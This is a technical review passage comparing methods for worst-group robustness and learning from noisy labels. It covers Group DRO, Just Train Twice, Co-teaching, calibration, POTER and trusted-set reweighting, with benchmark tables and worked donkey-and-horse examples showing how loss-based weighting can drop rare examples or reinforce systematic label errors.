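A simpler option than Group DRO is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, however, fixed weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 77.7%. The fixed weights appeared to overemphasise the smallest group at the expense of the others.

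### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes instead:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the full dataset, repeating the listed examples several times in each pass.

The researchers compared it with other methods, including CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. The table gives test accuracies in percent. Only Group DRO used group labels for the training data.

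| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 4 and nearly 8 points, respectively. Keeping the list of up-weighted examples fixed for longer seems to help. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the list every 10 passes and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

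The list of training images that the first model got wrong only roughly identified the rare group. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the worst-group training images, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. Liu and colleagues then replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit therefore came from giving more weight to the right groups, and the images that the first model got wrong were no more useful than others from the same groups.

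*Mind the Tail* (2026) supports this reading with a test on small subsets of Waterbirds. With the number of images from each group held fixed, choosing the hardest images gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 64.0% for the easiest and 63.7% for a random choice. So a high loss can help find an underrepresented group, but within a group the hardest examples may be the worst to learn from, at least when the training set is small.

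Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average rather than worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. For Learning from Failure, it fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. These methods may therefore not help someone who doesn't know which groups are at risk. But a small number of labels can be enough, such as 119 validation images on Waterbirds.

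### Recent work on rare groups

Researchers still use these methods as baselines. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes Group DRO and Just Train Twice among its eight baselines, and *SAGE* (2026), which takes a generative approach to rare groups, compares its method with Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure. Both papers use Waterbirds and CelebA, so much of the evidence still comes from a few benchmarks with known cues.

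Good results on these benchmarks may not carry over to other changes in the data, and doing well on a group as a whole doesn't guarantee good results on the rarer cases inside it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which the mix of species within the minority group differs between training and testing. Most of the existing methods tested had notably lower worst-group accuracy on this version.

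Some researchers now change only the last part of the network. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) learns features from one part of the data and retrains the final classifier on another. This method compared favourably with Group DRO and Just Train Twice. *HSFM* (2026) fits the final layer on one set of examples, then uses its loss on a set of hard examples to guide further training. The reasoning is that a network has often learned the useful features already but combines them wrongly. If so, hard examples may be most valuable for correcting the final classifier, and they may not need extra weight throughout training.

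## Whether loss can tell a wrong label from a rare example

Mislabelled and atypical examples both tend to have high losses. The case for favouring easy examples therefore depends on loss separating the two reasonably well.

Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs has 900 typical examples with low losses, 50 atypical examples and 50 mislabelled ones. The atypical and mislabelled examples have high losses, with the same distribution. Someone who knows that 5% of the labels are wrong drops the 50 photographs with the highest losses. On average, 25 of these are mislabelled and 25 are atypical. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.6% (25 of the remaining 950), but half of the atypical examples are gone. Dropping all 100 high-loss examples would remove every wrong label and every atypical example.

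The trade-off gets worse as atypical examples become more common. With 200 of them and 750 typical ones, dropping 50 photographs removes an average of only 10 wrong labels, along with 40 atypical examples, and still leaves 4.2% of the remaining labels wrong. Smooth weights don't help if wrong labels and atypical examples have the same distribution of losses, because any weight that depends only on the loss then has the same average in both groups. A method can therefore tell them apart only if their losses differ or if it uses other information.

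### When the small-loss rule provably works

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, prove that correctly and wrongly labelled examples have different losses under certain conditions. They assume that every image has one true class, and that an image of class $i$ gets the label $j$ with a probability $T_{ij}$ that depends only on $i$ and $j$. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest cross-entropy on the noisy labels gives label $j$ a probability of $T_{ij}$ on every image of class $i$. A correctly labelled donkey then has a loss of $-\log T_{\text{donkey, donkey}}$, and a horse labelled "donkey" has a loss of $-\log T_{\text{horse, donkey}}$.

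The small-loss rule works for this ideal model if, for every class $i$ and every other class $j$,

$$T_{ii} > T_{ij} \quad \text{and} \quad T_{ii} > T_{ji}$$

If the first inequality holds, the most frequent label for each class is the true one, so the model classifies every image correctly. If the second holds, class $i$ gets the label $i$ more often than any other class does, so among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labelled ones have lower losses.

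A model can learn to classify correctly from noisy labels even when mislabelled examples have lower losses than correctly labelled ones. Suppose annotators label donkeys "donkey" 40% of the time, "horse" 30% and "goat" 30%, and label horses "horse" 55% of the time and "donkey" 45%. A model that learns these frequencies exactly still classifies both animals correctly, because the right label is the most common one for each. But among photographs labelled "donkey", the mislabelled horses have a loss of 0.80 and the real donkeys have a loss of 0.92, so a rule that keeps the examples with the smallest losses drops the donkeys first. In tests on CIFAR-10, Gui and colleagues found that mislabelled examples could have lower losses than correctly labelled ones once half or more of the labels in a class had changed to one other class.

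The theorem assumes an ideal model, however, which gives the same probabilities to every horse, including the one standing in the sea. It therefore leaves out the correctly labelled hard examples that worry critics. A second theorem allows for imperfect models. The ordering still holds if every predicted probability is off by less than half the gap between the two rates, $T_{\text{donkey, donkey}} - T_{\text{horse, donkey}}$. With 18% uniform noise over ten classes, the gap is 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80, so the probabilities can be off by almost 0.40. If annotators confuse horses and donkeys 40% of the time, the gap is 0.20 and the error must stay below 0.10.

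A network's probabilities are likely to be furthest from the ideal on atypical examples, so the guarantee is least likely to cover them. Gui and colleagues accept that in practice the condition usually holds for only part of the training set. That can be enough to select a clean subset, but the subset will tend to consist of typical examples.

### Ranking losses within each class

The theorem only compares examples with the same recorded label. When the recorded labels differ, a correctly labelled example can have a higher loss than a mislabelled one. Suppose hens get the label "hen" 37% of the time and each of the nine other labels 7% of the time. Horses get "horse" 60% of the time and "donkey" 40%, and all the other animals have correct labels. Every class meets both conditions, but a correctly labelled hen has a loss of 0.99 and a horse labelled "donkey" has a loss of 0.92. Dropping examples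 in order of loss, highest first, would therefore remove the hen before the horse.

Gui and colleagues therefore rank examples separately for each recorded label. When noise moved CIFAR-10 labels between similar classes, such as from deer to horse, at a rate of 40%, ranking within classes raised the share of kept examples with correct labels from 92.0% to 95.0%. With 50% uniform noise, the share barely changed (94.6% and 94.7%), because uniform noise affects every class equally.

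Ranking within classes also lets the rule keep some examples with each label, so that no class is emptied. But the rule needs an estimate of each class's label noise rate to decide how many examples to keep, and Gui and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that these rates were known.

### Small classes in medical images

Class size doesn't appear in the theorem because the ideal model has learned every class perfectly. Real networks learn small classes late, and by then the small-loss rule may already have dropped most of the examples in those classes.

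*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, which compares ten methods on seven medical datasets, reports a case in which the correctly labelled images of two small classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. The dataset has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. The researchers added 20% instance-dependent label noise and trained with Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but early in training it dropped every correctly labelled image of the two small classes. It scored 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training, and its accuracy on both small classes was zero.

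With 50% noise, Co-teaching beat ordinary training overall, 65.7% to 55.4%, but the average hid worse results in most classes other than the largest.

Another experiment suggests that class size is the cause. The researchers took tissue images in nine classes of similar size and removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the original data with 20% noise, Co-teaching did better than ordinary training in every class. On the reduced data, it was still better overall (87.6% versus 82.5%) but worse on the small classes.

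Real labelling errors produced similar failures. For 1,600 photographs of retinas, community health workers supplied the training labels and a consensus of experts supplied the test labels. Over the last five passes of training, Co-teaching averaged 38.3% and ordinary training 46.4%. Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe of the five disease grades, and patients with those grades are probably the most important to find in a screening programme.

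Symmetric cross-entropy, a milder form of down-weighting, did better on the same photographs, averaging 56.0% over the last five passes. It adds a constant times $1-p$ to the ordinary loss. The gradients of the two terms give each example a weight of $a + bp$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, so the weight never falls below $a$, however hard the example is. The better result suggests that dropping hard examples entirely did more harm than favouring easy ones. However, ordinary training reached 61.5% at its best pass, compared with 58.9% for symmetric cross-entropy, which means that much of the difference arose late in training.

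### Random and realistic errors compared

The small-loss rule can also fail because it doesn't find the wrong labels. In *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*, Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (2024) studied images that can each have several labels. They made 20% of the label entries wrong in a set of aerial photographs with 17 possible labels, using two methods. The first flipped entries at random. Only about a fifth of the possible labels apply to each photograph, so most of these flips added a label that didn't belong. The second, mixed noise, removed each label from some photographs and added it to an equal number of others, so every label stayed as common as before.

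The table gives mean average precision on clean test images, in percent. Ordinary training with clean labels scored 80.9%.

| Training | Random flips | Mixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Co-teaching | 72.8 | 41.9 |
| Every wrong label removed | 79.9 | 78.5 |

Removing the wrong labels would have solved nearly the whole problem in both cases, but Co-teaching couldn't reliably find them under mixed noise. As it dropped more labels, the share of correct labels among those it kept rose from 80% to 98% with random flips, but never reached 85% with mixed noise. When it dropped a fifth of the mixed-noise labels, matching the error rate, about 60% of the dropped labels must have been correct, which is slightly worse than the even split in the count at the start of this section.

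Chelouche and colleagues also tested Co-teaching on 249,093 real images from sewer inspections, labelled with the defects that inspectors had reported. Inspectors often disagree, and a reported defect may not be visible in the image. To make a clean test set, eight experts relabelled 6,131 images, with three experts looking at each one. Co-teaching scored 55.7% and ordinary training 56.0%. The researchers' own method, which also corrects some labels and allows a different error rate for each defect, scored 56.6%.

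Chelouche and colleagues conclude that real errors resemble mixed noise more than random flips. The sewer results suggest that the large gains in tests with random errors may disappear in practice. Because these results are averages over twelve kinds of defect, they don't show whether Co-teaching hurt performance on the rare ones.

### Why rare examples are harder to correct

There is also a statistical reason to expect methods for handling label noise to fail on rare cases. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extends Feldman's long-tail theory to noisy data. In this model, an input appears $l$ times in the training set, each time with its own noisy label. The repeats represent similar photographs, so a small $l$ means a rare type.

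Liu first analyses loss correction, which uses known error rates to infer the likely true labels from the recorded ones. With two classes, it does better than memorising the noisy labels when most of the $l$ labels are right, and worse when most are wrong.

Suppose each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a rare type has three photographs. If two of the three labels are right, a model that memorises them gives the true class a probability of 67%, and loss correction raises this to 92%. If only one is right, loss correction lowers the probability from 33% to 8%. The chance that most of the labels are wrong falls quickly as the type becomes more common:

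| Photographs of the type | Chance that most labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 51 | 0.1% |

The same treatment therefore nearly always helps common types but often harms rare ones. Average accuracy may still improve, because common types make up more of the test data. Liu proves a similar result for peer loss, a method that doesn't require known error rates. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, does better than loss correction when most labels are wrong and worse when most are right.

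Liu doesn't analyse the small-loss rule, but the argument seems to apply to it. The probability a model assigns to a label depends heavily on the labels of similar examples. If two of three similar donkeys are labelled "horse", the third is likely to have the highest loss because its label is correct. Liu adds that rare inputs may be mislabelled more often, since people find them harder to recognise.

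### Giving hard examples more weight has the same problem

Methods that give hard examples more weight also have to distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones. In the Waterbirds training set, 4,555 birds appear on the usual background for their type and 240 on the other background. A model that relies on the background has a high loss on those 240 images, which should get more weight.

Now suppose 30% of the labels flip at random. The model has a high loss on the 168 exceptions whose labels are still correct, and also on about 1,367 mislabelled birds on their usual backgrounds. The other 72 exceptions have flipped labels that match their backgrounds, so their losses are low. The correctly labelled exceptions, which should gain weight, make up only 11% of the high-loss images, and nearly all the rest have wrong labels.

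Jo and colleagues tested several methods on Waterbirds with this kind of noise. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

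AFR retrains only the final layer of a network, with more weight on the examples it does badly on. KNN-RAD does the same kind of retraining after correcting labels to match those of similar images. POTER is the researchers' own method and doesn't use loss to set its weights. (The figures for Just Train Twice come from an earlier paper, so the comparison with it is less exact.)

Just Train Twice fails almost completely at 20% noise, as expected from the count, because it repeats every training image that its first model gets wrong. Group DRO's fall from 90.6% to 52.2% is more surprising, since it weights whole groups and has group labels for the training data. The fall may occur because the groups depend on the bird's label as well as its background. If the program forms them from the noisy labels, the "waterbirds on land" group contains about 39 real waterbirds and 1,049 mislabelled landbirds,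 so raising that group's weight teaches the model to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

The damage extends to other datasets. At 30% noise, Group DRO fell from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA and from 69.0% to 50.1% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. But AFR lost only about three points on CivilComments, because it had largely stopped giving hard examples extra weight. Jo and colleagues explain that validation data determines how strongly AFR favours hard examples, and that with noisy labels the best setting was close to equal weights.

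The case for keeping hard examples doesn't by itself justify giving them more weight. When many labels are wrong, a high loss is a poor guide to whether an example should get more or less weight.

### Averaging the loss over training

Several proposed remedies use other information alongside the current loss. The easiest to obtain is the example's own loss history. The loss on one example fluctuates from pass to pass, so Gui and colleagues average it over all passes. This requires a record of past losses but no extra labels.

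Averaging helped most under heavy noise. On CIFAR-100 with 80% uniform noise, 65.1% of the examples kept by average loss had correct labels, compared with 33.4% for Co-teaching and 40.8% for JoCoR, a related method. With 20% noise, all three were between 96% and 97.1%. Averaging seems to help by removing random fluctuations that can hide a real difference between correct and wrong labels.

An atypical example can have a high loss in nearly every pass, so its average loss can be high too. Maini and colleagues found that many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as mislabelled ones, which suggests that this is common in at least some datasets. Gui and colleagues report how many of the kept labels were correct, which doesn't show how many atypical examples the rule dropped.

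### Calibrating the model

Models are often underconfident about small classes and overconfident about large ones, which makes correct examples from small classes look mislabelled. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) corrects the model's probabilities before using them to look for wrong labels. If the model gives a set of examples a 0.6 probability of being donkeys, and 90% of them are donkeys, calibration replaces 0.6 with 0.9. It uses a separate set of labelled examples to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

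An example with two crescent-shaped classes of points illustrates the effect. One class has 90% of the data and the other has 10%, and each has five wrong labels. Without calibration, the ten points that the detector rated least trustworthy all came from the small class, so it would have missed every wrong label in the large one. After calibration, the ten included mislabeled points from both classes.

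Chibane and colleagues then tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, including one that used the loss directly and one that averaged the model's confidence margin over training. The wrong labels came from hand-written rules, such as one that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. These errors depend on the input, so the test is more realistic than one with randomly flipped labels. For each detector, they removed the suspicious examples, trained a new model on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data. They report that calibration significantly improved the results and stopped the detectors from wrongly treating examples from small classes as mislabelled. The gains remained when the calibration labels were noisy or few.

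This is good evidence that calibration reduces unfairness between classes, but calibration can't help much with rare examples within a class. In a two-class problem with a single model, it replaces each probability with another that depends only on the original. An unusual donkey and a mislabelled horse that are both labelled "donkey" and both have $p = 0.2$ therefore get the same new probability. Calibration can reverse the order of two examples only if their labels differ.

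### Comparing examples with a reference set

POTER, a method by Jo and colleagues, replaces loss with distance to a reference set of validation images. It measures this distance using features from a network trained on other data, so wrong labels in the training set can't distort the features. It compares each training image only with reference images that have the same label.

On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has a high loss on both a correctly labelled waterbird on land and a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". The simplest reference set for this dataset contains birds on unusual backgrounds. The correctly labelled waterbird gets a high weight because it is close to the reference waterbirds on land, while the mislabelled landbird looks different from them and gets a low weight.

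The calculation uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the cost of moving weight from a training image to a reference image is the squared distance between their features. For each training image, the method finds a number $f_i$, which measures how the total cost would change if that image had slightly more weight. It then sets

$$v_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

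where $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. Images that make the training set harder to match to the reference set get less weight. With the original labels, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means equal weighting.

Using nearest-neighbour distances instead of optimal transport lowered worst-group accuracy on the original data from 90.9% to 76.7%. When many similar training images are close to the same few reference images, nearest-neighbour distances give them all high weights. Optimal transport divides the limited weight of those reference images among them.

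POTER's clearest advantage appeared when Jo and colleagues put wrong labels only in the rare groups. As the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% with KNN-RAD, but only from 90.0% to 78.3% with POTER. KNN-RAD relies on the labels of similar training images, and at 60% noise most of those labels are wrong. Liu's analysis predicts this kind of failure. But on CivilComments, with 30% noise added to all groups, POTER was no better than AFR (63.1% and 63.3%).

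POTER does well partly because it has examples of the rare cases that matter. Its standard version needs validation images with correct labels and known groups, but the reference set can be small. On the original data, cutting this set from 599 images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%. With 30% of the reference labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. Using the entire validation set without group labels gave 89.3%, but birds on unusual backgrounds make up a much larger share of the Waterbirds validation set than of the training set.

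If a rare type is missing from the reference set, its images may be far from every reference image, and POTER then gives them little weight. Jo and colleagues say that missing subgroups remain an open problem. The method can protect rare cases that the reference set includes, which is useful in medicine, for example, where doctors know many of the conditions that a dataset underrepresents.

### Reducible holdout loss

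A second model can provide information without anyone having to name the rare groups. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, train one on a separate holdout set and choose training examples by the difference

$$\text{loss under the current model} - \text{loss under the holdout model}$$

The second term estimates how much loss would remain even after learning from other data. The difference, called the reducible holdout loss, is high for examples that the current model gets wrong but the holdout model gets right. Suppose four photographs have these losses:

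| Photograph | Current model | Holdout model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Horse labelled "donkey" | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Horse in the sea, similar horses in the holdout set | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Horse in the sea, none in the holdout set | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The rule prioritises the first example of a horse in the sea over the mislabelled horse, even though their current losses are equal. It also skips the typical horse, because there is nothing left to learn from it, so it doesn't simply favour easy examples.

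The holdout labels don't all have to be correct, since a model can still learn the main pattern despite scattered errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If annotators label most long-eared horses "donkey" in both the training and holdout sets, the holdout model learns the same mistake and gives those wrong labels a low loss, so the rule treats them as worth learning.

In the last row of the table, the losses barely distinguish the horse in the sea from the mislabelled horse. The holdout model can recognise a rare type only if its training data contains something similar, and the rarest types are the least likely to appear there. If an example is the only one of its type in either dataset, both models have a high loss whether its label is right or wrong, so someone has to look at the photograph to check the label.

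## What happens when the weights are learned from corrupted labels

Any method that sets example weights needs evidence about which labels are correct. That evidence usually comes from a model trained on the same doubtful labels, or from a small set that people labelled in much the same way. If the evidence contains an error, the weights can reinforce that error.

### The feedback loop

Suppose annotators often label long-eared horses "donkey". If the weights favour low losses, training can go as follows:

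1. The student learns to call some long-eared horses donkeys.
2. Its loss on the wrong "donkey" labels falls, and its loss on the correct "horse" labels of similar animals rises.
3. The weighting rule treats low-loss labels as correct, so the wrong labels gain weight and the correct ones lose it.
4. The next steps pull the student further towards "donkey", which widens the difference in loss.

How far this goes depends on how common the wrong label is. Suppose 60% of the photographs of long-eared horses have the label "donkey" and 40% have the label "horse". Let $p$ be the probability the student gives to "donkey" on these photographs, with the rest going to "horse", and assume the student can't tell the photographs apart. In ordinary training, the "donkey" labels pull the donkey score up by $0.6(1-p)$ and the "horse" labels push it down by $0.4p$. The net pull is

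$$0.6(1-p) - 0.4p = 0.6 - p$$

so the student settles at $p = 0.6$, the share of "donkey" labels.

Now weight each example by its own predicted probability, which is $p$ for the "donkey" labels and $1-p$ for the "horse" labels. The net pull becomes

$$0.6\,p(1-p) - 0.4\,(1-p)p = p(1-p)(2 \times 0.6 - 1) = 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ keeps rising towards 1 even though 40% of the data contradicts the label.

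If only 40% of the labels are wrong, the net pull is $-0.2\,p(1-p)$ and $p$ falls towards 0. The student becomes certain of the right answer, whereas ordinary training would have left $p$ at 0.4. This is the intended benefit of weighting by $p$. Whether the weighting helps or harms depends on whether the majority of similar examples are labelled correctly, and the loss gives no way to check this.

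In the 60% case, the student's top answer is "donkey" with or without the weights, so accuracy doesn't change, but the weights push the probability of that answer close to 1. Someone who checks every photograph with a top probability below 0.9 would find these horses after ordinary training but miss them after weighted training. Later corrections also have less effect. If new labels reduce the share of "donkey" labels to 45% when $p$ has reached 0.99, ordinary training pulls the donkey score down with a strength of 0.54, while weighted training pulls it down with a strength of only about 0.001.

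Milder weights cause a milder version of the same problem. With the weight $p^{0.7}$, from generalised cross-entropy, the student settles at $p = 0.79$ instead of 0.6. Steeper weights are more dangerous because the result starts to depend on where the student begins. With the weight $p^2$ and 40% wrong labels, the net pull is $p(1-p)(p - 0.6)$, so a student that starts above 0.6 for "donkey" becomes certain of the wrong label, even though most of the labels are right.

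A sharp cut-off can be even worse. At $p = 0.6$, the wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones 0.92. A threshold between these values drops every correct label in the group, so all the photographs the student trains on from that group are wrongly labelled "donkey".

Real networks can tell photographs apart and can eventually memorise each label, so these calculations describe training before much memorisation. But *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports the same loop in practice with DISC, a method that keeps examples whose labels get a high enough probability and adjusts the threshold during training. On tissue images with 50% instance-dependent noise, some wrong labels gained probability once the network had fitted them and passed the threshold, so DISC treated them as clean. On skin lesions with 20% noise, the network fitted wrong labels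 early and became less confident about correct ones. The number of correctly labelled examples in training then fell for most classes, and DISC dropped every correctly labelled example of one small class.

Despite the loop, DISC averaged 82.1% accuracy on the tissue images over the last five passes, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. A method that reinforces some errors can still raise average accuracy if it removes enough others.

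### Mentors taught from annotations

MentorNet DD learns from annotations that mark each recorded label as correct or wrong. Jiang and colleagues knew the true labels in their experiments, but elsewhere people would have to supply the annotations, and the mentor would reproduce their mistakes. If the people checking the labels also mistake long-eared horses for donkeys, they will mark "donkey" labels on those horses correct and "horse" labels wrong. The mentor, which doesn't receive the photographs, learns from these cases to give low-loss "donkey" labels a high weight and high-loss "horse" labels a low one. These weights continue the loop by reinforcing the same mistake in the model being trained.

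Accurate annotations can counteract the loop. Jiang and colleagues compute the mentor's inputs with the latest student. If the student has started to fit wrong labels, the mentor's next update will include mislabeled examples with low losses, and the mentor can learn from them to give low-loss examples less weight. MentorNet PD can't do this because it copies a fixed rule.

The mentor also takes the recorded label as an input, so it can learn to give a whole class little weight. Suppose 80 of the 100 "donkey" labels in its teaching set are wrong. The best estimate from the label alone is that a "donkey" label has a 20% chance of being correct. If an example's loss is four times as common among correct "donkey" labels as among wrong ones, the estimate rises to 50%.

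That is the right weight if the main training data has the same error rate. But if 90% of its "donkey" labels are correct, the same loss should give an estimate of 97%, so the mentor gives these donkeys about half the weight they should have. The student then learns donkeys more slowly, which keeps their losses high and leads the mentor to keep giving them too little weight.

### Wrong labels in the trusted set

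Learning to Reweight and Meta-Weight-Net give more weight to examples whose gradients agree with those of a trusted set. If 60% of the long-eared horses in that set are labelled "donkey", the trusted gradient pushes the student's probability $p$ for "donkey" up when it is below 0.6 and down when it is above. The student should therefore end up near 0.6 on these horses, copying the trusted set's error without becoming certain of the wrong label.

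Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, measured how much this matters. They trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 trusted images whose labels were either all correct or corrupted. They also tried replacing cross-entropy with the loss $1-p$ on the corrupted trusted set, while still training the student with cross-entropy. These are average test accuracies over five runs, in percent. In the last two rows, the noise flips labels from each class to two other classes.

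| Data and noise | Unweighted | Clean trusted set | Noisy trusted set | Noisy trusted set, loss $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 55.1 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two classes | 70.8 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to two classes | 43.0 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

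Under uniform noise, corrupting the trusted set lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 7 on CIFAR-100. Changing the loss on that set to $1-p$ recovered nearly all of this. When the noise moved labels to two classes, the corrupted set did about as well as the clean one under either loss.

Ghosh and Lan prove that this should work under uniform noise. Like Zhang and Sabuncu, they use the fact that the loss $1-p$ sums to a constant over all labels. In their noise model, a label stays as it is with probability $1-\eta$ and is otherwise replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes. The randomly drawn labels contribute nothing to the expected gradient, so it equals $1-\eta$ times the gradient of the clean set. Its direction is right on average, though any one mini-batch is noisier. Ghosh and Lan's bound on how fast the mentor converges also gets worse by a factor of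 at least $1/(1-\eta)$, or 2.5 at 60% noise.

The proof doesn't cover labels that move to one or two particular classes. With two classes, the loss $1-p$ on the trusted set produces the same force, $p(1-p)(2a-1)$, as weighting by $p$, where $a$ is the share of wrong labels. This force helps when $a$ is below one half and harms when $a$ is above one half. Ghosh and Lan accept this limit and say that learning becomes infeasible when the wrong class is in the majority, which happens at a 50% error rate if labels move to one class and at 67% if they move to two.

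They also checked whether the mentor's weights could identify wrong labels. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher weight than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of labels moved to two classes, the score was 0.95 with a clean trusted set. With a corrupted trusted set, it never rose above 0.25 during training, so wrong labels usually had the higher weights. With the loss $1-p$, the score with the corrupted set was 0.97.

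Wrong labels may have received more weight here because the errors were consistent. If horses are labelled as donkeys in both the training and trusted sets, the mislabelled examples in the two sets have similar gradients. Under uniform noise, the gradients from wrong labels point in many directions and partly cancel out. Shu and colleagues found that nearly all the large weights went to correctly labelled images when the trusted set was clean and the training errors were random.

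Yet test accuracy was almost the same in all three cases: 90.3% with the clean trusted set, 90.7% with the corrupted set and cross-entropy, and 89.8% with the corrupted set and $1-p$. The most accurate student was trained with the most misleading weights. Ghosh and Lan point out that the weights stayed in a narrower range with the loss $1-p$, which may explain why better detection didn't improve accuracy. Good test accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a mentor has found the incorrect labels, which is a problem for learned weighting in general.

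### LiLAW with a noisy validation set

Moturu and colleagues ran a similar test on LiLAW, the method with three learned numbers. They fixed the training noise at 20% and randomly changed between 0% and 90% of the validation labels. LiLAW improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.67 points with correct validation labels, and by 0.56 to 0.60 points when 40% or more of them were wrong. In another test, where half the training labels were wrong, the gain was 1.29 points with a clean validation set and 1.35 with a noisy one.

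Moturu and colleagues present this as robustness, but another explanation is that the validation labels have little influence, right or wrong, because $\alpha$ always falls and $\beta$ always rises. Other tests fit this explanation. Validation sets ranging from 5% to 30% of the size of the training set gave gains between 0.90 and 1.62 points, with no clear trend. At 50% noise, starting values from (5, 1, 2) to (100, 10, 20) for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ all gave accuracies between 76.3% and 76.8%.

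The validation errors in these tests were also uniform, so the results provide little evidence about validation sets with systematic errors, such as one in which annotators have labelled most long-eared horses "donkey".

### Small and unbalanced trusted sets

A method can still learn bad weights from a trusted set with perfect labels if the set leaves out some types of example. Ren and colleagues found that 15 trusted images were almost enough for good average accuracy, but a set that small will miss most rare types. If long-eared horses make up 0.5% of the data, a random trusted set of 100 photographs has a 61% chance of containing none. With 1,000 photographs, the chance is below 1%.

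Class balance matters too, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis of trusted-set weighting shows how. At the start of training with two classes, an example's weight changes in proportion to

$$y_i \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, y_j$$

where the sum is over the trusted set, each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $K$ measures how similar two photographs are in their effect on the network. Suppose $K$ is 0.9 for two animals of the same kind and 0.5 for a horse and a donkey, since all the photographs have something in common. The table gives the result for two trusted sets of 100 photographs. A positive number means that the weight rises.

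| Training example | 50 horses, 50 donkeys | 80 horses, 20 donkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Horse labelled "horse" | +20 | +62 |
| Donkey labelled "donkey" | +20 | −22 |
| Horse labelled "donkey" | −20 | −62 |
| Donkey labelled "horse" | −20 | +22 |

The balanced set separates correct labels from wrong ones, but the unbalanced set raises the weight of everything labelled "horse" and lowers the weight of everything labelled "donkey", even though all its own labels are correct. The bias should shrink as the student learns the trusted horse examples and their gradients get smaller, but by then the examples labelled "donkey" may have lost most of their weight.

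Zhang and colleagues' proof for similarities like these assumes that the student's errors on the trusted set average almost zero, which is likely at the start if the classes are balanced. They also warn that the weights are easier to disturb when the trusted set is small. Their method first subtracts the trusted set's average features from every example. In this calculation, this alone gives all four kinds of example the right sign, even with 80 horses and 20 donkeys.

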